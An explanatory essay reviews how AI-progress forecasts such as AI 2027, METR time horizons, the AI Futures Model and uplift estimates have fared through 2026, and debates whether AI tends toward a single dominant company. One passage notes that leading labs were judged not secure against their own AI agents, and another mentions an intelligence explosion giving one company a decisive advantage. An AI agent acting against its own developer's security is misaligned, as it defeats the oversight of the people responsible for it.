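Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues published *AI 2027* on 3 April 2025. The scenario describes a fictional company, OpenBrain, that fully automates its coding early in 2027 and has superintelligence by the end of the year. They wrote it one period at a time, continuing each from the last, then discarded the whole draft and repeated the process.

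In February 2026, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions*, compared it with what had happened. Their method works roughly as follows:

1. Choose something measurable in the scenario, such as the leading company's revenue, and find the date when it reaches today's real value.
2. Divide the time this took in the scenario by the time it took in reality. A pace ratio of 1 means that events are on schedule, and 0.5 means that they are moving half as fast.
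3. Group the ratios by subject, so that a subject with many measures doesn't dominate, and average the groups.
4. Divide the time the scenario allows for a later event by this average.

For example, OpenAI's valuation reached $500 billion in October 2025, about six months after publication. In the scenario, the leading company reached that valuation in June, after roughly two and a half months. The pace ratio is therefore about 0.4.

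The overall result was about 65% of the predicted pace. By August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, put it at 70 to 90%, depending on which measures they included and how they averaged them. The individual results varied widely:

| Subject | In the scenario | In reality |
|---|---|---|
| Score on SWE-bench Verified | 85% by mid-2025 | 74.5% |
| Leading company's annualised revenue, late 2025 | $18 billion | About $20 billion |
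| Leading company's valuation | $500 billion in June 2025 | $500 billion in October 2025 |
| Speed-up of AI research from AI help | A level the authors assumed for April 2025 | Reached only around the end of 2025 |
| Chinese AI companies | The government merges their projects by mid-2026 | No sign of this by August 2026 |
| Public concern about AI | Rises | No rise in the survey the authors chose |

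Most of the qualitative description of 2025 held up well. AI agents appeared, struggled with everyday errands and became much more useful for programming. Some of this was easy to predict, and Lifland and Kokotajlo say one long passage, about how companies train models to follow written rules, was already true when they published it. The description of mid-2026 was less accurate. Besides the merger in China, the scenario has OpenBrain secure against criminal hacking groups and disgruntled employees by then. Lifland and colleagues did not think Anthropic or OpenAI had reached that level in August, because neither was secure against its own AI agents.

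### From a pace to a date

There are 21 months between April 2025 and the start of 2027, when coding is fully automated in the scenario. At 75% of the scenario's pace, those 21 months take 21 ÷ 0.75 = 28 months, which moves the date to about the start of August 2027. Superintelligence comes 33 months after publication in the scenario, at the end of 2027, and the same calculation gives a date for it:

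| Pace | Full coding automation | Superintelligence |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | March 2027 | April 2028 |
| 75% | August 2027 | December 2028 |
| 65% | December 2027 | June 2029 |
| 60% | March 2028 | November 2029 |

This calculation assumes that the pace will stay the same. But AI companies have been increasing their computing power and research staff very quickly, and Lifland and Kokotajlo expect that growth to slow. They estimated the effect with the AI Futures Model, their group's mathematical model of AI progress. They first adjusted the model to match the dates for a 65% pace, assuming no slowdown, and then added the slowdown. This moved the predicted date for coding automation from late 2027 to mid-2028, and for superintelligence from mid-2029 to mid-2030. The date for superintelligence moved further because the effects of slower growth had more time to accumulate. The model leaves out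 AI's help in designing and making better chips, which would make both dates earlier.

The August date of mid-2027 has no such correction. Kokotajlo gave it little weight, moving his own forecast only one month earlier because of it.

### How much the average hides

Lifland and Kokotajlo were grading their own work and had reason to want a good result, but at least one outside reviewer was more generous than they were. *Checking in on AI-2027* (2025) found that essentially every prediction for August 2025 had come true by the end of September, so the scenario was only about a month ahead of reality. Lifland and Kokotajlo, by contrast, reported that the best SWE-bench score at the end of 2025 was still below what they had predicted for mid-2025.

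The averaging method made a large difference. Seven of the 15 numerical predictions in the February grading were about computing power, and they tend to rise and fall together because they all depend on how fast companies build data centres. Averaging by subject gave 58 to 66% of the forecast pace, while counting each prediction separately gave a mean of 75% and a median of 84%. Coding automation would arrive around May 2027 at 84% of the forecast pace and around April 2028, almost a year later, at 58%. Averaging by subject is more sensible because computing power is an ingredient of progress, not a measure of what AI can do.

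For the August grading, Lifland and colleagues dropped the benchmark predictions for mid-2025 and the computing predictions for late 2025 because they were old. SWE-bench had been one of the slower measures, so part of the improvement since February may come from leaving it out. They could also grade only what they had predicted, and several of the benchmarks they now consider most important did not exist in April 2025.

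Estimates of the pace of progress can vary widely even on a single measure. On METR's 80% time horizon, AI was moving at 1.04 times the pace of a typical run of the authors' 2025 model in which AI outperforms human coders by March 2027. But the ratio was only 0.66 when measured against the graph they originally published, which contained an error. For company valuations, the ratio was 0.44 in February, but a few months later Lifland thought valuations were about on schedule, based partly on trades in private shares.

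The most serious objection concerns uplift, the factor by which AI help speeds up work. In the scenario, AI leads to superintelligence by speeding up AI research, so uplift matters more than revenue or data centres. Second Thoughts pointed out that the forecasters' own figure for uplift was 17%, far below the 65% average.

Kokotajlo replied that the 17% was misleading because in April 2025 he and his co-authors had overestimated how much AI was already speeding up research. They later lowered that estimate, so uplift looked far behind even though it had since grown about as fast as they expected. In his own reply, Lifland described the pace as "17% slower" than predicted. That would mean 83% of the predicted pace, which doesn't fit Kokotajlo's explanation or the August grading, in which uplift was still far behind the other measures.

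The two interpretations give very different dates for full coding automation. If uplift is growing at 17% of the predicted pace, the 21 months to full coding automation become more than ten years, which moves the date to 2035. If uplift is growing as fast as predicted but started about nine months behind, the date moves only to around October 2027. Kokotajlo's explanation is plausible, but it depends on estimates that he and his colleagues made, because nobody can observe uplift directly.

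By November, METR estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as it had historically, and that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. If that is right, AI's contribution is five months ahead of the scenario rather than behind it, according to Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*. They all now think that AI able to replace a company's human researchers will probably arrive in 2027, unless someone deliberately slows development. In August, even Kokotajlo, the most bullish of them, gave this only a 50% chance of happening before 2029.

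The new estimate covers only one company and is imprecise: METR would not be surprised by any figure from 1.3 to 3 times the historical rate. Lifland and colleagues also published quickly and warned that their modelling might contain errors. Still, the estimate answers much of the objection from Second Thoughts, because uplift, the measure that had looked furthest behind schedule, may now be ahead. This apparent change took only nine months, so a precise pace ratio for uplift is not very reliable.

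One reader of Second Thoughts complained that *AI 2027* is really two stories, with fairly ordinary progress until early 2027 and then a sudden leap. Even with better measurement, success in predicting the first is weak evidence for the second. Second Thoughts argued that people who expect an explosion and people who expect slower, messier change would not disagree much about events until AI was very advanced. Lifland expected useful evidence before then, though he thought it would need careful interpretation. The speed-up of research is the best candidate for such evidence, because it should surprise the sceptics more than the scenario's authors.

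### FutureSearch's later date

FutureSearch, a forecasting company, studied the models behind the scenario before it was published and forecast a later arrival for a superhuman coder, an AI that can do any coding task the best engineer at a leading AI company can do, but much faster and more cheaply. Its median was 2032, compared with March 2027 in the scenario. FutureSearch expected research bottlenecks, commercial distractions and government intervention to slow AI companies down.

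A year later, a forecaster writing in FutureSearch's *AI 2027 Update* (2026) found the similarities between the scenario and real events unnerving. In the scenario, a model becomes a good hacker as a side effect of learning to code, and OpenBrain later keeps a more capable model to itself. In April 2026, Anthropic reported that its Mythos Preview model had found thousands of serious software vulnerabilities, and that this ability came from general improvements in coding and reasoning. It gave only about 40 organisations access to the model. The forecaster moved their forecast for a superhuman coder from 2032 to 2031.

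That is a small change given the worry expressed in the review, but the similarities were not strong evidence about the date. The forecaster acknowledged that a story's accuracy is hard to measure, and some of the comparisons are loose. In the scenario, for example, the company sidelines or fires individual employees who sympathise with AI safety. The review compares this with the Pentagon's decision to label all of Anthropic a supply chain risk, which a judge then blocked.

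FutureSearch's forecast of a superhuman coder in mid-2031 requires a large slowdown, which the measures did not show by August 2026. At 75% of the scenario's pace, the 16 months to that August covered about 12 of the 23 months of progress that the scenario places before a superhuman coder. For the remaining 11 months of progress to last until mid-2031, the pace would have to fall to about a fifth of the scenario's. That could happen if the last steps are much harder than the scenario assumes, or if money and computing power run short.

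Lifland's and Kokotajlo's medians have moved more than FutureSearch's. By January 2026 Lifland's median for full coding automation was early 2032, which seemed to favor FutureSearch's forecast. In April he and Kokotajlo each moved their medians about a year and a half earlier, Kokotajlo's to mid-2028, according to *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*. Their main reasons were that METR's time horizon was doubling about every four months, rather than the five and a half they had assumed, and that new coding agents had impressed them.

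### Cotra's ten tasks

Ajeya Cotra, a researcher who has long worked on forecasting AI, made a set of predictions with a much shorter deadline. In January 2026 she listed ten tasks on her blog, Planned Obsolescence, and gave AI about an 80% chance of being able to do each of the five easier ones by the end of the year. She gave each of the five harder ones about 20%. She checked them in August on Planned Obsolescence (2026), with a lot of help from two AI models:

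| Area | Easier task (80%) | Status on 13 August | Harder task (20%) | Status on 13 August |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Playing games | Play Pokémon as well as a typical ten-year-old | Done | Match a top player at *Slay the Spire 2* | Not done |
| Logistics | Organise a child's birthday party | Unclear | Organise a wedding for 100 guests | Far from done |
| Video | Make a four-minute film with a coherent plot | Close | Make a film that could pass for a festival entry | Not done |
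| Game design | Make a simple two-hour visual novel | Probably done | Make an excellent ten-hour text adventure | Not done |
| Mathematics | Solve the hardest 2026 Olympiad problem | Done | Write a paper fit for a top journal | Ambiguous |

Cotra concluded that AI was reaching her milestones 30 to 50% faster than she had predicted. It was well ahead of her predictions in mathematics, slightly ahead in games, and roughly on schedule in logistics and video.

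Her 30 to 50% is an overall impression, and the counts themselves don't show such a large difference. If the chance of each success were spread evenly over the year, about three of the easier tasks and fewer than one of the harder ones should have been done by 13 August. On a generous count, three easier tasks and one harder one had been. The ten tasks alone are therefore compatible with forecasts that were about right. She may still have been too cautious, because AI improves during the year and successes should come somewhat later than an even spread implies.

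Several of the grades are also uncertain. One of the AI models judged that somebody had probably already used AI to organise a child's party without publicising it, while the other judged that nobody had yet. Both rated the film as very close, but when Cotra asked for examples, they found only simpler scenes, such as fish swimming. She had counted the mathematics paper as done because AI had settled more than a dozen open questions. Readers objected that AI still couldn't explain its results well enough to write the paper alone. AI's later solutions to the Navier–Stokes problem and the Riemann hypothesis leave no doubt that it can do the mathematics, but they don't show that it can write the paper alone.

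Some of her numerical forecasts also look too low. Her median for METR's 50% time horizon at the end of 2026 was 24 hours, up from just under five, and by early March she thought this was clearly too conservative. She expected OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to have combined annualised revenue of $110 billion in December, but two of them had reached $100 billion by August. The year before, her forecast of $17 billion was little more than half the actual figure.

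In January Cotra had also given a 10% chance that AI could do nearly all of the leading company's AI research by the end of 2026, and a 5% chance of AI better than the top human expert in every field. She did not think faster progress on the ten tasks should automatically raise these probabilities, although rescaling a scenario's timetable to match that progress would raise them. She had chosen the tasks partly because they were easy to specify, and such tasks also tend to be easier for AI. This selection problem also affects any pace ratio based on benchmark scores.

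## Trend extrapolation and models of AI speeding up AI research

Many forecasts of AGI within a few years start by extending the trend in METR's graph, which plots each leading model's time horizon against its release date. The AI Futures Project has called the graph "the best benchmark currently available for extrapolating to very capable AIs", according to Transformer's *Against the METR graph*. To get a date from the trend, a forecaster also has to decide how long a time horizon would indicate AGI and how much AI will speed up AI research.

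### How METR measures time horizons

METR pays skilled programmers, machine-learning engineers and cybersecurity specialists to do a set of tasks, and times them. For most tasks, the length is the geometric mean of the successful attempts. An AI agent then tries each task six times, and METR fits a curve on which the chance of success falls as tasks get longer:

P(success) = 1 / (1 + e^(−k(log₂H − log₂t)))

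Here t is the time the task takes a person, H is the 50% time horizon, and k sets how steeply the chance of success falls with task length. When t equals H, the exponent is zero and the chance of success is 50%. The 80% horizon is the shorter task length at which the same curve reaches 80%.

A two-hour horizon means that an AI agent succeeds about half the time on tasks that take people two hours. The agent itself usually finishes much faster. The success rate is an average across tasks, so the agent may do much better or worse on a particular one. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that GPT-5, which had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes, always succeeded on about a third of the tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest.

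The people METR times are new to the task, so an employee who already knows the project would often be faster. The tasks are also tidier than most jobs, because they are self-contained and a program can check the result. METR found that agents did worse on messier tasks, and that horizons in other fields grew at similar rates from very different starting points.

### How fast horizons have grown

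In January 2026 METR added tasks, fixed or removed others and measured 14 models again. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) compares the doubling times:

| Period | Doubling time, old tasks | Doubling time, new tasks | Growth per year, new tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days | 196 days | 3.6-fold |
| Since 2023 | 165 days | 131 days | 6.9-fold |
| Since 2024 | 109 days | 89 days | 17-fold |

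The new tasks lowered the estimates for two versions of GPT-4 by 35% and 57% and raised GPT-5's by 55%, which made the recent trend line steeper. The models themselves had not changed, so extending the line for several years will give a noticeably different date depending on which tasks METR included.

So far, simple extrapolation has underestimated progress. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025, had a horizon of about an hour. Doubling every seven months would have raised that to six or seven hours by autumn 2026, and doubling every four months would have raised it to about 27 hours. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that by then OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra could finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that horizons were doubling every 3.6 months. The comparison is rough because METR had added much longer tasks in the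 meantime.

The faster growth may come from a change in method rather than from AI improving itself. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* fitted several kinds of curve to four measures of ability and checked how well each curve predicted data not used to fit it. Three of the four measures had accelerated, apparently because of reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. A forecaster who extrapolates the faster trend is assuming either that reasoning models still have much room to improve or that something equally useful will follow them.

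### Why long horizons are hard to measure

Long tasks are expensive to write and to test on people. The January set had 31 tasks of eight hours or more, but METR had timed people on only five of them, and the other 26 lengths were estimates. Claude Opus 4.5's horizon was measured at 5 hours 20 minutes, with a range from just under 3 hours to about 12. In May 2026 METR warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with that set. The original set had only 14 tasks of one to four hours, the range that mattered most in 2025, and their topics were public, so a company could have trained for them, even by accident (*How to game the METR plot*).

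The 50% and 80% horizons used to rise together, but Mythos Preview's 50% horizon was at least 16 hours and its 80% horizon only about three. Measurement noise may explain the gap by inflating the recent 50% figures, according to *METR Time Horizons*. METR (2026) argued that errors in the task lengths push the best models' 50% horizon up and their 80% horizon down. Its rough correction would cut the 50% horizon by about 30% and raise the 80% horizon by about 20%, leaving Mythos at around 11 hours and a little under four. The ratio between the two would fall from about five to about three. METR could not rule out a cut to the 50% horizon of anywhere from zero to 60%.

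The growth rate of METR's time horizons is more reliable than the horizons themselves. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, redid the calculation treating human times as uncertain instead of exact. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version, but a systematic error in the human times could change the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The doubling time could also be wrong if METR gave its harder tasks to its best people, which would make those tasks look shorter than they should. The check did not test for this bias.

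A doubling of the time horizon may also reflect a larger gain in ability at some lengths than at others. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that tasks taking people two minutes and tasks taking them 30 were almost equally hard for AI, while above 30 minutes difficulty rose steadily with length. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Leading models moved through the easier range between 2023 and early 2025, which could explain some of the acceleration in those years, but not why the horizon still doubled about every 3.7 months in the nine months from Claude 3.7 Sonnet to Claude Opus 4.5.

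*General capability* (Lewis, 2026) makes a broader version of this objection. One degree Celsius is the same amount of extra heat anywhere on the scale, but no measure of AI ability has units like that, so nobody can say whether ability itself is growing exponentially. This is right, but it matters less for forecasts of a particular milestone, which only require the measure to keep rising predictably until it reaches a meaningful level.

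Finding that level is harder, partly because the horizon depends so much on the kind of task. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* forecasts that by the end of 2026 AI will have a 50% horizon of years to decades on software tasks that need few new ideas and whose results are easy to check, but about a week on METR's broader set of tasks.

### How the AI Futures Model works

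The AI Futures Model, first published at the end of 2025, treats AI progress as a loop:

1. More computing power and better algorithms raise effective compute, which combines the two.
2. As effective compute rises, AI can do a larger share of coding. The model adds up human and AI work to get total coding labour, and from that the uplift.
3. AI also gets better at "research taste", the skill of choosing which experiments to run.
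4. Faster coding and better experiments produce better algorithms, which raise effective compute again.

The loop doesn't have to end in an explosion. Better AI speeds up the search for the next improvement, but that improvement is usually harder to find, and experiments still need computing power. Progress accelerates only while the speedup from better AI outweighs these two obstacles. In August 2026 the group also began to account for the time companies need to train a new model before they can benefit from a better algorithm, which made very fast explosions less likely in its model.

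The model needs to know how much effective compute an Automated Coder takes. Since nobody has built one, the group estimates this in three ways:

| Method | What it extends | What the forecaster must guess |
|---|---|---|
| Time horizon | Length of coding tasks | The horizon an Automated Coder needs |
| Uplift | Speed-up of coding from AI help | The uplift an Automated Coder would give |
| Revenue | Sales of the leading AI developer | Its sales when an Automated Coder arrives |

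Guesses about the necessary horizon differ widely. In April 2026 Kokotajlo lowered his figure for the 80% horizon from three years of human work to one year. Lifland's figure in the original model was about 125 years. The gap between one year and 125 years is about seven doublings, or about 28 months at four months per doubling.

The gap matters less if growth is superexponential, meaning that each doubling takes less time than the one before. Suppose the first takes four months and each later one takes 10% less. All the doublings together, however many there are, then take 4 ÷ 0.1 = 40 months, and after that the horizon is infinite. The table starts from Mythos Preview's 80% horizon of about three hours and assumes 2,000 working hours in a year:

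| Horizon needed | Steady doubling every 4 months | Each doubling 10% shorter |
|---|---|---|
| 1 year of work | 37 months | 25 months |
| 125 years of work | 65 months | 33 months |

The argument for superexponential growth is that an AI better than people at tasks of every length has, by METR's definition, an infinite horizon, so growth in the horizon must eventually accelerate. A physicist objected in a discussion on the AI Futures Project's blog that someone who codes for a quarter of a 40-year career does ten years of coding, so an AI with a ten-year horizon would already be superhuman. The horizon could then keep growing at its old rate, just as chess programs have kept improving steadily long after overtaking people. Kokotajlo still preferred the superexponential curve but agreed that a steady trend with a lower required horizon was a reasonable view, and the model lets users choose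 it.

The AI Futures Project now gives uplift the most weight, partly because people disagree about the curve's shape. A reader of the blog objected that a programming team could become twenty times faster and still need its last programmer. The reply was that AI has been taking over coding gradually, so the speed-up is a fair guide to how much coding is left to automate.

Revenue is easy to observe, but a company can sell more without getting closer to AI that works unaided. Growth in the whole industry's revenue can also accelerate when no company's growth does, because the fastest-growing company becomes a larger share of the total. Todd (2026) calculates in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that frontier companies' combined revenue grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annual rate of eightfold in early 2026. Yet OpenAI's revenue had been growing three-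 to fourfold a year and Anthropic's tenfold. If two companies of equal size grow 3.5-fold and tenfold every year, their total grows 6.8-fold in the first year and 8.3-fold in the second. The AI Futures Project avoids this problem by using one company's revenue, and it assumes that growth will slow to between five- and sevenfold a year.

All three methods gave similar dates for the Automated Coder, which made Kokotajlo slightly more confident. This agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because the same people guessed the inputs to each method and all three use the same model of how effective compute grows. Lifland had also seen results from a simple version of the uplift method before choosing his uplift figures. Even so, the dates are very uncertain. Kokotajlo's median from the uplift method alone was October 2027, with an 80% range from November 2026 to May 2031.

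### A worked example with uplift

The simple version needs only three numbers and a pocket calculator. An uplift of 1x means that AI gives no help, so the model tracks uplift minus one and assumes that it doubles at a constant rate:

months left = doubling time × log₂((target uplift − 1) / (current uplift − 1))

Kokotajlo's medians in August 2026 were an uplift of 2x, a doubling time of five months and a target of 20x. Uplift minus one has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes log₂(19), or about 4.2 doublings. At five months each, that is 21 months. The other rows change one number at a time:

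| Change | Doublings | Months | Automated Coder |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.2 | 21 | May 2028 |
| Doubling time of 3.5 months | 4.2 | 15 | November 2027 |
| Target of 32x | 5.0 | 25 | September 2028 |
| Current uplift of 4x | 2.7 | 13 | September 2027 |
| Current uplift of 1.2x | 6.6 | 33 | May 2029 |
| Current uplift of 1.04x | 8.9 | 44 | April 2030 |

The target has little effect on the forecast, but the current uplift has a large effect, especially near 1x, because going from a 4% speed-up to a 20% speed-up takes more than two doublings. Few managers would notice the difference between those two speed-ups in their own company, but it moves the forecast by almost a year.

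The doubling time is also shaky. In surveys of Anthropic's staff, reported uplift rose from 1.25x to 4x in seven months. Uplift minus one grew twelvefold, so it doubled about every two months. Mythos Preview, the model in the second survey, was ahead of Anthropic's usual trend, and correcting for this gives about 3.5 months. Kokotajlo chose five months out of respect for Lifland and Greenblatt's view that growth was slower. He argued that staff probably exaggerate, but that this hardly affects the growth rate if the exaggeration is constant. This is less convincing because the two figures come from different surveys. The first is a median among 30 of the heaviest users of Anthropic's coding tool, and the second is a geometric mean.

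### The 2025 model and the changing dates

The model behind *AI 2027* was cruder, and the best-known graph of its forecast contained an error. The graph showed the 80% horizon reaching four hours at the end of 2025. When GPT-5 came out that August with a horizon of 25 minutes, a commenter on *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025) called the figure strong evidence against the *AI 2027* model and doubted that any AI system would reach eight times that length by December. Mythos Preview reached three hours only in spring 2026.

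The drawn curve, however, rose about 1.6 times as fast as the model's typical runs that reach a superhuman coder by March 2027. Readers who rejected the forecast because actual progress was slower than the graph showed were largely reacting to an error in the graph.

Critics had a better case against the superexponential curves, which made the model's dates depend strangely little on what AI could already do. If today's horizon in the example above were only a tenth as long, the date for a one-year horizon would be 13 months later with a constant doubling time, but only four months later if each doubling were faster than the last. Lifland had not fully trusted the model either. Its date for a superhuman coder was December 2028, but he set his own median at 2030 to allow for mistakes he hadn't found. In August 2026 he thought 2030 looked closer to the truth.

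The forecasters moved their own dates later, then earlier again. Lifland explained on AXRP that the scenario's timetable was close to Kokotajlo's median when the team began writing. Kokotajlo's median for AGI had slipped to December 2030 by January 2026, then moved earlier, to about mid-2029 in April and around November 2028 in August. Lifland's dates followed the same pattern.

Some of these shifts in forecasts were noise. Kokotajlo moved his forecast later at the end of 2025 mainly because he decided to trust the new forecasting model over his intuition. In April, one reason for the shift to earlier dates was that METR had changed its tasks, which shortened the estimated doubling time without any new progress. The newly released AI models were real evidence, however, because they continued the fast trend that some people had wrongly predicted would fade.

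Frequent changes aren't in themselves a sign of bad forecasting. If a forecaster's probabilities are well calibrated, the squared changes to a probability that starts at p, including the final jump to 0 or 1, add up on average to p(1 − p). In 2026 Redwood Research's estimate that AI research would be fully automated by the end of 2028 rose from about 15% to just under 30%. The square of that change is about 0.02, out of an expected total of 0.13. The shifts of two or three years in Kokotajlo's median are also small compared with his 80% interval in early 2026, which was more than twenty years wide.

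### Is AI already speeding up AI research?

The most direct way to measure uplift is a randomised trial, in which developers do some tasks with AI and others without it. In METR's first trial, experienced developers using early-2025 models took 19% longer with AI, though they believed it had made them about 20% faster. METR's *February 2026 Progress Report* (2026) says later models probably speed developers up.

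METR (2026) called the follow-up trial's data very weak evidence about the size of the change. More developers refused to take part because they didn't want to work without AI, and those were probably the people AI helped most. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, and it could not reliably time people who ran several agents at once. The estimated speedups of 1.04x to 1.2x are probably too low, and Kokotajlo treats 1.04x as roughly the minimum.

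Staff surveys probably err in the other direction. When Anthropic used one in February 2026 to argue that its models were far from automating research, METR (2026) objected to the small sample, the coarse answer options and the framing of the questions. Anthropic had also counted a missing answer as a "no". METR agreed that the risk was very low, but for other reasons.

A third approach starts from output. In the second quarter of 2026, Anthropic was producing about eight times as much code as before. METR (2026) published a calculation of what this implies for research. If coding once took half of a researcher's time, a standard economic formula gives an uplift of 8^0.5, or about 2.8x. This assumes that each line of code is worth as much as before. If half of the code is padding, the uplift falls to 4^0.5, or 2x. If all of the code is useful but coding took only 30% of the time, the uplift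 is 8^0.3, or 1.9x. The formula also assumes that extra code can make up for a shortage of everything else. If it can't, even free and instant code would only double the output of a researcher who used to spend half their time coding. Some of METR's own staff disagree with the calculation.

METR's assessment of Anthropic avoided this problem by measuring progress directly. For eleven weeks from August 2026, METR staff examined internal data on benchmarks, computing power, staffing and AI use, and interviewed about 15 employees. The main measure was Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the score had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams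 Building AI* (2026) reports that faster growth in training compute did not explain the acceleration.

METR guessed that AI caused about 80% of the acceleration. If so, progress without AI would have been about 1.2 times the old rate, and AI raised it by two-thirds, to twice the old rate. That is a large effect, given that AI slowed experienced programmers down in early 2025.

The estimate depends on how the scores are analysed, though. Other reasonable methods gave anything from 1.1 to 2.9, and including every developer's models gave 1.4. METR suggested that this last figure may be lower because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than its rivals'. Outsiders can't check which explanation is right. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic removed most of the evidence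 METR had found most informative, because it might help competitors.

Anthropic's own estimate had been lower. In August it said publicly that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026), Anthropic put its central estimate just below two in the private version of that report and considered a figure above two plausible. METR calculated a speedup of 1.97 from one of the company's indicators.

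### Whether organisations set the pace

METR's estimate covers only well-specified tasks. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026) reports METR's newer results, which included open-ended work. METR asked models to design evaluations of AI, and its researchers found none of the designs useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Companies can train a model on millions of mathematics and coding problems because a computer can mark the answers, but it takes months or years to find out whether a research direction was a good choice.

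Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan made this gap part of a wider argument in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, also from November 2026. They expect AI to keep improving quickly, but to transform society only as fast as people and organisations change. They take the automation of AI research seriously without assuming that it leads to superintelligence. Simple arithmetic supports their view where AI speeds up only part of a process. If design takes a fifth of a new drug's development time, and trials and approval take the rest, instant design would make the whole process only 1.25 times as fast.

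An intelligence explosion, however, needs only a few AI companies to reorganise their own research, and doesn't need hospitals or regulators to adapt. These companies are unusually willing to reorganise, as the rapid spread of AI-written code at Anthropic shows. The organisational argument is therefore strong against forecasts of sudden economic change, but much weaker against forecasts of superintelligence inside a laboratory.

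The gap in judgement is a bigger obstacle there, because AI companies also have to choose what to work on. Brendan Halstead of the AI Futures Project cites preliminary results in which Claude Opus 5 matched human experts in research taste, but only on tasks with checkable answers. He still cut the model's 70% chance of an Automated Coder by January 2030 to 60%, partly to allow for obstacles the model leaves out. METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop research at Anthropic from accelerating further over the next year.

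## Why some forecasters expect a single winner

Forecasters who expect a single winner give two different reasons. The economic argument is that a leading model costs a great deal to develop but very little to offer to one more customer, so the biggest company can undercut everyone else. That company would come to dominate the market even if AI never became superintelligent. The speed argument is that the first company whose AI does most of its research will pull away before anyone can catch up. This would require something like an intelligence explosion, and it would give the company a decisive strategic advantage, possibly over governments as well as competitors.

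### Why AI looks like a natural monopoly

Anton Korinek, an economist at the University of Virginia, and Jai Vipra made the economic case in a working paper for the Institute for New Economic Thinking (INET). According to INET's *Neural Network Effects*, a summary of the paper, training a leading model already cost hundreds of millions of dollars in 2024. Running it was relatively cheap, so a company with more customers could spread the training cost across more of them. One model can also edit text, write code and help with medical diagnosis, which lets its developer enter new markets at little extra cost.

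Korinek and Vipra also thought the early leaders had secured chips, skilled researchers and private data that newcomers would struggle to get. Free text on the internet was running out, and website owners were closing off what remained. Economic Policy's *AI monopolies*, which covers an earlier version of the research, reports that 79% of major US news sites were blocking OpenAI's data-collection software. A popular model might also improve faster because its users generate data for training, and people who are used to one system may not bother to switch.

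The market did not look like this in October 2024. Fourteen companies had models better than the original GPT-4, and OpenAI had cut the cost of generating output by 92% in about a year and a half. Some observers thought the leading laboratories were barely covering their running costs.

But we would also expect a price war in the early stages of a natural monopoly. When companies sell nearly identical products, competition pushes the price down towards the cost of running the model, which leaves nothing to pay for training. The companies with the least money then drop out. Fierce competition today is therefore only weak evidence against a monopoly later.

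Korinek and Vipra warned of a monopoly or an oligopoly, in which a few companies share the market. Their warning would therefore be correct if three companies survived, unlike a forecast of a single winner.

### Whether the fixed costs are large enough

The fullest reply is *AI Is not a Natural Monopoly*, an essay for the Minnesota Law Review by the philosopher Goldstein and the law professor Salib (2026). They argue that a fixed cost keeps competitors out only if it is large compared with the market. Training GPT-5 may have cost about $1 billion, while running ChatGPT for all its users costs perhaps $5 billion, and OpenAI expected more than $13 billion of revenue in 2025.

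These figures can be turned into a simple example. Suppose a market brings in $13 billion a year, and serving all the customers costs $5 billion however many companies share them. Each company must also pay its own development costs:

| Number of companies | Total cost if each spends $1 billion on development | Total cost if each spends $5 billion on development |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | $6 billion | $10 billion |
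| 2 | $7 billion | $15 billion |
| 4 | $9 billion | $25 billion |

In both columns, one company can serve the market more cheaply than several could, which is the textbook definition of a natural monopoly. But four companies can still cover their costs if development costs $1 billion, while even two can't if it costs $5 billion.

Goldstein and Salib's $1 billion is the cost of a single training run, and staying at the frontier costs much more. They acknowledge that the leading companies lose money, and think the likely cause is investment in research, development and growth. If a company must repeat much of that spending every year to keep up, its fixed costs are much larger than their comparison suggests. But AI revenue has been growing several-fold a year, so the market could support more companies if development costs grow more slowly.

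Goldstein and Salib's better argument is about companies that follow the leaders at a distance. Epoch AI estimated that the cost of training a model to a given level of performance halves about every eight months. GPT-4 cost more than $100 million to train, but in late 2024 the Chinese company DeepSeek trained a better model, V3, for just over $5 million. Critics objected that the $5 million left out the cost of the research behind the model. Goldstein and Salib reply that OpenAI's figure for GPT-4 left out research too, and that anyone can now repeat DeepSeek's work for about the same price.

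The cost of the most advanced models has meanwhile been doubling every six months, according to Economic Policy. If that trend and the fall in the cost of matching existing models both continued for two years, training a leading model would cost 16 times as much as now, while matching today's best model would cost an eighth as much. Few companies could then afford to train a leading model, though many could afford one as good as today's best. A leader could charge monopoly prices only for capabilities that cheaper models lack, and Goldstein and Salib think cheaper models catch up in about six months.

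They expect this to continue because ability rises slowly with computing power, so a company that spends much less can still get close to the frontier. How much this protects customers depends on the work. A slightly worse model is good enough for most everyday questions, but a small difference in ability could matter a great deal in cybersecurity or AI research.

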